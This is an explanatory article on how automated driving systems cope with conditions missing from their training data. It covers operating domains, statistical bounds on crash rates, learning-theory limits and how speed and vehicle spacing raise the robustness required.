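# How self-driving systems perform in conditions they were not trained for

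## Self-driving systems, their operating limits and what makes an environment novel

A self-driving system, technically called an automated driving system (ADS), is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle in traffic. It performs the whole driving task within stated limits, without a human watching. The best-known developer is Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that operates driverless taxis in American cities. Its vehicles have driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

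Developers train the neural networks in self-driving systems on driving data from particular places, seasons and traffic. The vehicles then encounter conditions missing from that data, such as a city with different types of junctions, a flooded street or a freeway lane coned off by a work crew. Researchers call a difference between training conditions and operating conditions a distribution shift. An input that resembles the training data is in-distribution, and one that does not is out-of-distribution (OOD).

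### From sensors to steering

The older way to build an ADS divides the work among modules that run in sequence. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a cyclist is about to pass a parked van. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar (ranging by laser) measures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, and radar measures the cyclist's distance and speed, even in rain. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects and lane lines. The prediction module estimates that the cyclist will swing out around the van, the planning module picks a path and speed that leave room, and the control module converts the plan into steering and braking. The sequence repeats many times a second.

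Engineers like this arrangement because they can trace a fault to one module. Its weakness is in the hand-offs between modules. A detector typically passes on a box and a label such as "pedestrian" and drops the surrounding scene, which might have shown that the pedestrian was directing traffic. Errors also pass from one module to the next, so if perception misclassifies a traffic light, even a flawless planner will plan the wrong action. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

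An end-to-end model replaces the sequence with one trained network that maps sensor input to a planned path, or directly to steering and speed. An early example, ALVINN (1989), was a small neural network that chose a steering curve from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser laser image. Many of its successors use imitation learning, in which training adjusts the network until its output matches recorded human driving. Many current versions still build an internal overhead view of the road or a list of objects, so Guan and colleagues define "end-to-end" by how the model is trained, with developers optimising all the parts together for the final driving plan. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), Tesla's Full Self-Driving software switched to this approach with version 12.

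Waymo's design falls between modular and end-to-end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar signals, and a slower vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) for rare scenes. The company's example is a burning vehicle ahead, where the right decision is to turn round even if the lane is clear. A third component predicts other road users' movements and proposes a path, which Waymo says a separate layer then checks against physical limits and traffic law. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the designs of Waymo, Tesla and the British developer Wayve resemble each other more than the usual contrast suggests. All of these systems also contain networks that learned from a finite set of examples, so the label "modular"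 or "end-to-end" is a poor guide to how a vehicle will cope with something unfamiliar.

Detailed maps reduce how much of a new place is unfamiliar to a self-driving system. Before its cars operate in a new area, Waymo maps the lane markers, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks. The car's software then matches this map against live sensor data to find the car's exact position. The map acts as a prior, a starting estimate that the sensors confirm or correct, and leaves more of the onboard computer's capacity for whatever has changed. A map of a new city shows the shape of its junctions, but it contains much less information about how local drivers behave, and it can be wrong where roadworks have moved a lane since the last update.

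### Who deals with the unexpected

Whether an unfamiliar scene is dangerous depends partly on who is supposed to handle it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard most of the industry uses, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both, while a human supervises throughout. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADSs). A Level 3 system drives by itself but may ask a person in the car to take over, and it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. When the system cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.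 A Level 5 system also has no restrictions on where and when it can drive.

These levels describe how the driver and the system are meant to divide the work of driving, not how well the system drives. Under the standard, a motorist who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver. The law tends to treat responsibility similarly. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the driver remains responsible at Level 2, and liability passes to the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards.

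If a Level 2 car misjudges a flooded underpass, the person supervising it should brake. A driverless taxi has only its own software and perhaps remote assistance, which is advice or confirmation from a person elsewhere. In an example from SAE International, a vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The automated driving system still does all the driving.

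The difference also affects how much a record of past driving shows about a system. Waymo argues that human supervisors unconsciously handle novel situations themselves, so supervised miles don't show everything a driverless car would have faced. Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim, since its rivals have built on driver assistance. But the claim is plausible, because a supervisor who slows early for an odd-looking junction leaves no record of what the system would have done there.

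### The operating limits and the training data

Developers state a system's limits as its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they designed it to work. An ODD can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that may drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Until recently, the Level 3 systems on German motorways worked only in good weather, on approved stretches, at up to 60 km/h.

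The training distribution differs from the operational design domain (ODD). It is the range of conditions in the data from which the system learned, together with how often each occurs. People describe an ODD in words like "urban streets" and "rain", while a network receives pixels and laser points. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) separates these two descriptions and also distinguishes everything that occurs in the target domain from the sample of it in developers' data sets. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" as separate conditions that an input to a learned component should meet.

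A scene can be within a self-driving system's operational design domain (ODD) but outside its training data. Suppose a taxi service's ODD covers a certain city and includes rain, and a storm floods a dip in the road deeply enough to hide the kerbs. The street is still within the ODD unless the developer has excluded standing water. But if no training recording showed water that deep, the scene is outside the training data. A scene can also be outside the ODD but within the training data, within both, or outside both.

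| | Inside the training data | Outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A dry, mapped city street with ordinary daytime traffic | A flooded street in a city where the service operates in rain |
| **Outside the ODD** | A tornado that a simulator generated for training, for a service that halts in storms | An unpaved mountain track, for a system built and trained for city streets |

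The odd-looking case in the lower left cell is realistic because developers train on simulated events as well as recordings. Waymo (2026) lists a tornado and an encounter with an elephant among the scenes its simulator can produce. Training on such scenes may help a vehicle that goes outside its operating limits, but it does not guarantee that the vehicle can operate there.

The upper right cell matters most for safety because it covers conditions in which the developer has declared the system fit to drive without direct support from the data. Good practice is to try to keep this cell small. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that developers list the variables of the ODD, such as brightness and weather, and make their training and test data traceable to them. It also acknowledges that it is difficult to determine exactly how much data a given precision requires. *Probabilistic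 Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that no list can contain every conceivable driving situation, so any ODD covers situations that nobody considered when defining it. Even a change to the car can create a gap in the data. A different camera, for example, produces different pixels from the same streets and weather, which is why the *Dataset Definition Standard* asks developers to collect data with equipment as close as possible to what the vehicle will carry.

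SAE International recognizes that a system can run into trouble even within its ODD. In one of its examples, a Level 4 vehicle encounters unannounced roadworks and cannot get past until a remote assistant supplies a new path. The boundary of the ODD can also be unclear. A Level 3 highway system whose ODD requires visible lane lines may continue over a short stretch of faded lines by following the car ahead, then hand over to the human when the lines disappear for longer.

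A network may handle an out-of-distribution scene correctly, and it may make mistakes in a kind of scene it has processed thousands of times. But when a scene is out of distribution, the developer no longer has the usual reason to expect the network to succeed.

### Five kinds of novelty

"Unfamiliar" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest kind of novelty is a change in appearance. The road, the vehicles and the rules are the same, but night, fog or snow alters how they look to the sensors. Researchers call this covariate shift. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) judge it relative to a particular network's training set in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, and the word "novel" makes sense only relative to such a reference. Whether fog is novel, for example, depends on whether the network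 was trained on foggy images.

Changed geometry means that the road layout differs from those in the training data. For example, a system trained on right-angled crossings may encounter a five-armed roundabout, or a freeway where cones guide traffic across the old lane markings. Each surface and sign may look familiar even though the training data has no example of the correct path. A map helps with the roundabout but may not show the temporary route marked by the cones.

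Unknown objects are things for which the network has no category, such as a mattress on the carriageway or an animal that never appeared in the training recordings. Keser and colleagues call this semantic shift. The vehicle can avoid an object without identifying it, since lidar can detect that something solid is there. Problems arise when the right response depends on what the object is, as in SAE International's example of an empty bag.

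A change in traffic rules or in how people behave can change what a self-driving system should do, even when the scene looks almost the same. Where traffic keeps left, oncoming cars are normally on the right, and the system must choose the opposite lane from the one it would use where traffic keeps right. A police officer's hand signals can override a green light. Waymo cites such signals at a collision site as a situation far outside its system's standard training data, and uses its vision-language model to help interpret them. More images of the same streets would not solve this problem unless they included examples of the new rule.

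The fifth kind arises without any change in the outside world. For example, a system trained to imitate human drivers can drift slightly towards the kerb on an ordinary bend. The drivers in the recordings rarely let this happen, so the training data contain few examples of a car at that angle or of how to steer out of it. The system's next command is therefore less reliable, the car drifts further, and the errors compound. Guan and colleagues trace some collisions and departures from the route to this process. They also describe how the developers of ChauffeurNet, an imitation-trained planner, added artificially disturbed driving to the training data so that the network could learn to recover. An open-loop test, which only compares the system's plan with a recording, cannot expose the problem because the car in the recording never drifts.

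Real scenes mix these kinds of novelty. A flooded street changes the road's appearance, hides its geometry and requires the unusual decision to stop or turn back on a road that is legally open. Separating them still helps engineers, because training on more images of wet roads may improve how a system handles the changed appearance without improving its decision about whether to continue.

### Robustness

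Robustness is the performance that a system retains under a named change. A statement about it needs a measure of performance (trips completed without a collision, for instance), a reference condition and a specified change. For a measure on which higher is better, one can write

R(c) = M(c) / M(0)

where M(0) is the score in the reference condition and M(c) the score under change c. A value of 1 means that the change cost nothing. The ratio should appear beside the scores themselves, because a system that drives badly everywhere also has a ratio of 1.

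A single overall score hides most of this. For example, two hypothetical systems might be tested on a set of trips, 1 per cent of which involve snow. System A completes 99 per cent of its trips in clear weather and none in snow, or 98.01 per cent overall (0.99 × 0.99). System B completes 98 per cent in both. A scores slightly higher overall, though its robustness to snow is 0 and B's is 1. An operator in Phoenix might reasonably choose A, but in Minneapolis A would strand passengers every winter.

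The choice of measure can hide as much as the average does. A taxi that stops safely whenever it snows is useless in snow, but a count of collisions alone would make it look perfectly robust. The severity of the conditions also matters. "Rain" may mean a drizzle or a cloudburst, and a result for a drizzle is little guide to how a system will perform in a cloudburst.

### Kinds of evidence

Regulators already combine several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for ADSs in June 2026. The proposal for one of these regulations, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and road tests, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated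 use) and monitoring after deployment.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Statistics and learning theory | Under which assumptions can a proof limit the error in unseen conditions? |
| Analysis of speed and spacing | How much less room for error does a vehicle have at motorway speed, or close behind a truck? |
| Experiments on recorded driving | Do detection and planning still work on data from another city or in other weather? |
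| Closed-loop simulation, where the system's actions change what happens next | Does the system recover from its own mistakes? |
| Deliberate searches for failure, test tracks and drives in unfamiliar cities | Which conditions break the system, and do simulated failures recur in a real vehicle? |
| Tests of monitoring and fallback | Does the system detect an unfamiliar situation early enough to respond safely? |
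| Trials of platoons, lines of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic speed control | Do real vehicles hold short gaps when the leader brakes or the radio link fails? |
| Crash statistics from driverless fleets | How often do these vehicles crash, compared with human drivers in similar places? |
| Incident reports and recalls | Which unfamiliar conditions have defeated systems in public service? |
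| Safety cases, type approval and permits | What must a developer demonstrate before deployment, and who checks it? |

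## What statistics and learning theory can prove about unseen conditions

The simplest statistical proof about a self-driving system uses a fleet's record of n miles without a serious crash. The fleet's true rate of serious crashes may still be above zero, because a fleet can avoid them by luck for a long time. Statistics can put an upper bound on that rate, but the bound applies only to driving like that in the record.

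### The rule of three

Let the true rate be r crashes per mile, the same on every mile, and let the miles be independent of each other. The chance of driving one mile without a crash is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. For small r this is very close to e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

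e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system drives n miles without a crash, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate at about 3/n per mile. For example, three million miles without a crash support the claim that the rate is below about one crash per million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Its benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its own rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

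The required distance has hardly changed since. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a distance of 272 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a national rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. But the first half of 2025 was also safer than the second, so the full-year rate is the better benchmark. Location makes a larger difference. NHTSA estimates that the 2025 rate was 0.57 in Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico, so showing that a system matches the local rate would take 526 million miles without a death in Massachusetts and 188 million in New Mexico.

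These distances are minimums because they assume that nobody dies. If one death occurs, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n, and the national figure becomes 431 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a fatality rate near the human one to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, with an 80 per cent chance that the test detects the difference. If the true improvement were only 5 per cent, the distance would be 215 billion miles. More common events need far less driving, and 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough to bring the bound for such injuries down to the human rate.

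Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before deployment. When they wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Driverless fleets have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, so the distances required by the simplest version of the calculation are now achievable. The calculation's assumption that every mile carries the same risk is a more lasting problem.

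### Why miles do not carry over to new conditions

A fleet's overall crash rate is an average over the conditions it drives in. If condition i makes up a share w_i of the miles and has its own crash rate r_i, then

r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_k r_k

Moving to a new city changes the share of driving done in each condition and may add conditions that were absent before. An upper limit on the average rate in the old city does not limit the average in the new one unless something is known about the rate in each condition.

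In a hypothetical example, a fleet has driven 200 million miles, 2 million of them in heavy rain. It has had 20 serious crashes, none of them in heavy rain, so its overall rate is 0.10 per million miles. By the rule of three, its rate in heavy rain could be as high as 3 / 2,000,000, or 1.5 per million miles, which is about fifteen times the rate in other weather.

The operator now expands to a city where heavy rain makes up 5 per cent of the miles. If the rate in other weather stays the same, the new overall rate could be anywhere between these two values:

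- With no risk in rain: 0.95 × 0.101 = 0.096 per million miles
- With the rain rate at its ceiling: 0.95 × 0.101 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.171 per million miles

The second value is 71 per cent above the rate in the fleet's record, although neither the software nor the risk in any single kind of weather has changed. A less extreme crash rate in rain would also be easy to miss. At 0.5 crashes per million miles, five times the rate in other weather, the fleet would still have had a 37 per cent chance of driving its 2 million rainy miles without a crash. To show that rain is no more dangerous than other weather, the fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles in rain without a crash. With 1 per cent of its miles in rain, that would take 3 billion miles of driving in total.

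There is even less evidence for each combination of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain and roadworks, have 1,024 combinations. If 200 million miles were spread evenly over them, each combination would have about 195,000 miles, and driving those miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is likely to be below about 15 per million miles. If the fleet has never driven in a condition, the number of miles is zero and the rule of three gives no upper limit.

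### The heavy tail

Developers can fix each problem as it appears, but how well this works depends on how many different problems there are. Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, illustrated this in a set of slides with a hypothetical vehicle that has one unsafe "surprise" per million miles. Testing it for a billion miles would produce about 1,000 surprises.

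In one version there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The developer sees each kind about ten times in testing and, with luck, fixes them all. In the other version there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing reveals only 1 per cent of them. Even if every fix works, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

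A distribution has a heavy tail when very many rare events together have a large probability. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that ordinary things in unusual combinations make the tail especially long. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The training data may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but no examples of this difference. He also warns that retraining on a known failure may not remove it, so the assumption that every fix works is optimistic.

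Whether real driving has closer to 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000 is an empirical question, and probability theory offers some ways to approach it. The coupon-collector formula gives the average number of surprises a fleet meets before it has met every kind. For N equally common kinds, this is about N × (ln N + 0.58). With 100 kinds, it is 519 surprises, or 519 million miles at Koopman's rate of one surprise per million miles. With 100,000 kinds, it is 1.2 million surprises, or 1.2 trillion miles, more than a third of the distance Americans drove in 2025.

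The coupon-collector formula requires N, which nobody knows. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, needs only the log of what has happened so far:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all surprises seen)

In Koopman's 100-kind version, almost every kind has turned up several times by the end of testing, so the estimate is close to zero. In the 100,000-kind version, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are each the only one of their kind, and the estimate is 99 per cent. A developer could tell the two situations apart without knowing N. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen kinds by squaring the number of kinds seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice. With 990 kinds seen once and about 5 seen twice, it gives 98,000 unseen kinds,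 close to the true 99,000. A count as small as 5 would make Chao's estimate very rough, and when some kinds are more common than others, the formula gives only a lower limit.

Both estimates depend on how engineers sort events into kinds. If they group all stop-sign errors together, they will see fewer kinds of event that occur only once and may wrongly conclude that little remains to be discovered. The estimates also assume that future surprises come from the same source as past ones. Engineers can use a log from Phoenix to estimate how often new surprises still occur there, but not how often they occur in Boston.

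### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes learning harder. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are rare and each involves a very large number of variables, so most driving data contain almost no information about these events. They see this as the essential problem, rather than the shape of the tail.

Their theorem concerns the way neural networks learn. At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates from each one how the network's parameters should change. It then averages these suggested changes, which together form an estimate of the gradient. Suppose only a fraction q of examples is safety-critical. Liu and Feng compare the ordinary average with an average in which the software sets the contribution of every normal example to zero. They make two assumptions:

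- The contributions of normal examples cancel out on average, so these examples add noise but no useful direction.
- The typical squared size of a contribution is the same for normal and critical examples.

Both averages then point in the right direction in expectation, but the ordinary one has at least 1/q times the variance of the other. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the software needs about a million times as many examples to reach the same precision. The variance is inversely proportional to the event's frequency, so halving the frequency doubles the variance. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in q.

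The assumption about normal examples fits some tasks better than others. It suits Liu and Feng's example, training simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car, because uneventful driving contributes very little to that task. But a network that is learning to drive does get useful information from uneventful miles, including how to keep in its lane. Liu and Feng say their assumptions simplify the analysis and need not hold strictly in practice, but the factor of 1/q is not a measurement of any real training run. They also report that common techniques for rebalancing data work for ratios of up to about a thousand normal examples to one rare one, while the ratio for safety-critical perception often exceeds a million.

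Liu and Feng disagree with Koopman less than it appears, because their theorem depends only on the total frequency of critical events, which is the same in both of Koopman's versions. The number of different kinds of event matters when a developer tries to find and fix them one at a time. Liu and Feng suggest training on more rare-event data, building models that reason and generalise better, and preventing dangerous situations from arising. For testing, they favour accelerated methods that concentrate on critical moments.

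### Carrying confidence from an old environment to a new one

The rule of three ignores everything an assessor knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could defend. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and their co-authors developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains for autonomous vehicles, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method reports the least favourable conclusion from all the priors that agree with them.

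In a single environment, suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the probability of failure per driving scenario is at most a, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger value b. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at a and the rest just above b. After n scenarios without failure, the confidence in the claim is

C = θ(1 − a)^n / [θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With θ = 0.8, a = 1 in 10,000 and b = 1 in 1,000, about 1,730 clean scenarios bring the confidence to 95 per cent, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. With θ = 0.5 the number rises to about 3,270, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also presents the method as a way to make testing feasible when confidence is already fairly high.

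Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extend the method to a change of environment. Their example is an unchanged vehicle that has driven through the winter in one city and will now drive there in summer. They use the same values of θ, a and b for both seasons and add one belief, held with 90 per cent confidence, that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. They hold this belief because adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving.

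After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported confidence that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 is 0.844 without any winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. By this calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. If this is right, evidence from the old environment is still worth only roughly an eighth as much as evidence from the new one, and the new environment here, summer, is probably easier than winter.

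The stated assumptions do not seem to support figures this high, however. The prior in the following table agrees with all of them:

| Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 |
| 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |

After 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of 0.847 for this prior, so the least favourable conclusion cannot be higher than that. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the confidence falls to 0.755, below the assessor's initial 0.8. It falls because a very long clean winter is more likely with the vehicle in the second row, which never fails in winter but often fails in summer, than with one that is merely good in both seasons. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues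 omit the proof of their theorem, so it may rely on a further, unstated assumption.

The argument depends mainly on the belief that the new environment is no worse, which often does not hold where people most want to transfer evidence. An operator moving from Phoenix to Minneapolis has no grounds for that belief. Even in the easier season, a smaller share of adverse scenarios helps only if the assessor's list of them is complete. If low sun blinds the cameras in summer and nobody listed it, the comparison of 14 and 9 per cent is misleading. The vehicle must also stay the same, but developers often update their software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that carrying confidence over from earlier versions of machine-learned components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed.

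A more cautious way to use the method is to gather evidence in the new environment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator limits the risk of early deployment, then expands in stages as safe operation in each period raises the conservative estimate for the next.

### Two results from learning theory

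Learning theory approaches the problem from the side of the network. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on the error of a classifier h that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian:

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ d + λ

The first term on the right is the classifier's error in the old environment. The term d measures how much the two environments differ in ways this type of classifier can detect. Two classifiers that training could have produced may disagree more often in one environment than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference in frequency across all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier of this type could achieve across both environments.

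The formula separates two kinds of novelty. Snow changes the appearance of a street, which makes d large. λ is large when the same image calls for different decisions in the old and new places, as when traffic keeps to the other side of the road, because no single classifier can then be right in both. More unlabelled images from the new city can help to estimate d, but estimating λ requires correct answers from that city, which the developer does not have before deployment.

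If, for illustration, the old error is 1 per cent, d is 0.3 and λ is 2 per cent, the limit on the new error is 18 per cent. The theorem would still hold if the true error were only 1.5 per cent. Large networks can usually tell snowy images from clear ones almost perfectly, which pushes d towards 2 and the limit above 100 per cent. Estimating d from a finite sample adds a term that grows with the network's complexity. The theorem also limits the average error per image, not the crash rate. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect them in the next, or may keep missing them until the car reaches them.

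The other result concerns the compounding errors of imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how fast they can grow with the length of a trip. Suppose the network differs from the human driver in a fraction ε of decisions when it is in situations that the human would have reached. Each decision can cost between 0 and 1, and a trip has T decisions. Then

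cost(network) ≤ cost(human) + ε T²

The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can affect every later step. At each step, the network has at most an ε chance of making its first mistake. In the worst case it never recovers, and each remaining step, up to T of them, adds 1 to the loss. Summing over the T steps where the first mistake could happen gives an extra loss of at most εT². If mistakes did not affect later situations, the extra loss would be only εT.

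A network that makes ten decisions a second and differs from the human in 1 out of 10,000 makes 600 decisions in one minute, and the limit on the extra penalty is 36. In ten minutes it makes 6,000 decisions and the limit is 3,600, so a trip ten times as long has a limit a hundred times as high. In an hour it makes 36,000 decisions and the limit is 129,600. The penalty for that trip could not exceed 36,000, so the formula no longer gives a useful limit.

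Real cars usually do much better than this, because a small error on an ordinary road leaves time to correct it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 that growth can be close to linear if a human labels the situations the network reaches and mistakes can be corrected with limited harm. But ε is also specific to the conditions in which the developer measured it. It may be ten times as high in a new city, and the developer cannot find its value from either theorem without data from that city.

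## How speed and close spacing raise the robustness required

The limits in learning theory count every error equally, but the harm from an error depends on the vehicle's speed and the space around it. A network's half-second delay in recognising an unfamiliar object may be harmless on a city street but cause a serious crash on a freeway.

### Stopping distance and recognition range

Suppose an obstacle becomes recognisable and a car's brakes take hold τ seconds later. At speed v, the car covers vτ in that time. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so braking adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is

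d = vτ + v²/(2a)

The tyres, brakes and road surface determine a. *Longitudinal Control of Vehicles in Traffic Microsimulation* (2020) approximates the maximum braking force of an all-wheel-drive vehicle as braking efficiency times friction times weight. With an efficiency of 0.9 and a friction coefficient of 0.8, plausible for dry asphalt, the deceleration is about 7 m/s². If water cuts the friction to 0.45, it is about 4 m/s². Real wet roads vary a great deal, so these values are only illustrative. With a delay of half a second, the stopping distances are:

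| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h), a city street | 24 m | 36 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h), a freeway | 79 m | 128 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay and quadruples the braking distance.

To stop in time, the car must recognise a stationary obstacle from at least this far away. An unfamiliar object tends to lengthen the delay before braking. A network might detect a mattress in one image and miss it in the next, and a cautious design may wait for several consistent detections before braking hard. Each extra second adds 15 m to the stopping distance in the city and 30 m on the freeway, so a total delay of 1.5 seconds raises the wet freeway distance to 158 m.

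The number of pixels the object covers also falls with the square of its distance, so at 128 m it covers about 29 times fewer pixels than at 24 m. A network that reliably identifies odd objects in city driving may therefore fail to identify them at freeway range.

Late recognition can lead to a high-speed collision because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. If the car on the dry freeway recognises the obstacle at 60 m instead of 79 m, it has three-quarters of the distance it needs but still hits the obstacle at 16 m/s (59 km/h). Misjudging the road has a similar effect. If the car plans its braking for a dry road but the road is wet, it is still moving at 20 m/s at the point where it planned to stop. An unfamiliar road surface may not be visible in the camera images, since a thin film of oil or ice can look like ordinary asphalt.

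A car can compensate by slowing down. If D is the distance at which it can count on recognising an obstacle, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = √(a²τ² + 2aD) − aτ

For D = 60 m and a half-second delay, this is 26 m/s on the dry road and 20 m/s on the wet one.

### The gap behind another vehicle

A vehicle following another one needs less room than this, because the one ahead also takes some distance to stop. Suppose both travel at speed v and the leader brakes at a_L until it stops. The follower starts braking τ seconds later, at a_F. The leader covers v²/(2a_L) and the follower covers vτ + v²/(2a_F). The follower avoids a collision if the initial gap is at least the difference:

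d = vτ + (v²/2)(1/a_F − 1/a_L)

The formula holds when the follower brakes no harder than the leader, because the vehicles are then closest after both have stopped. The following table uses a speed of 25 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a leader that brakes at 6 m/s²:

| Follower's braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 2.5 m |
| 5 m/s² | 12.9 m |
| 4 m/s² | 28.5 m |

Doubling the delay from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds would add only 2.5 m to each gap, while losing 1 m/s² of braking would add more than 10 m. The delay would have to rise to about 0.5 seconds to have the same effect. An unfamiliar road surface, a heavy load or worn brakes can therefore matter more than a slow radio link.

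The required gap also depends on the order of the vehicles. If a vehicle that can brake at only 4 m/s² leads one that can brake at 6 m/s², the follower needs a gap of only about 6 cm plus whatever margin the operator wants. However, putting the vehicle with the weakest brakes in front increases the leader's braking distance from 52 m to 78 m. The operator must also know how well each vehicle can brake in that day's road conditions.

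*Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* (2016) bases its minimum following distance on both vehicles' braking and the sum of their worst-case delays. It assumes that the leader never brakes harder than its claimed maximum. That assumption fails if the leader hits something. If the leader stops almost instantly, a follower that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 55 m instead of 2.5 m. A leader that fails to recognise an unfamiliar obstacle therefore endangers the vehicles behind it as well as itself.

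Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings*, simulated emergency stops by a string of six cars with brakes of different strengths. The cars drove at 30 m/s with a time gap of one second, which at that speed is a distance of 30 m. In each of 10,000 runs, the researchers drew every car's maximum braking at random from a published distribution for passenger cars. Some cars could not stop in time behind cars with stronger brakes. In another 10,000 runs, the cars also shared their accelerations by radio, and collisions were less frequent and involved fewer vehicles.

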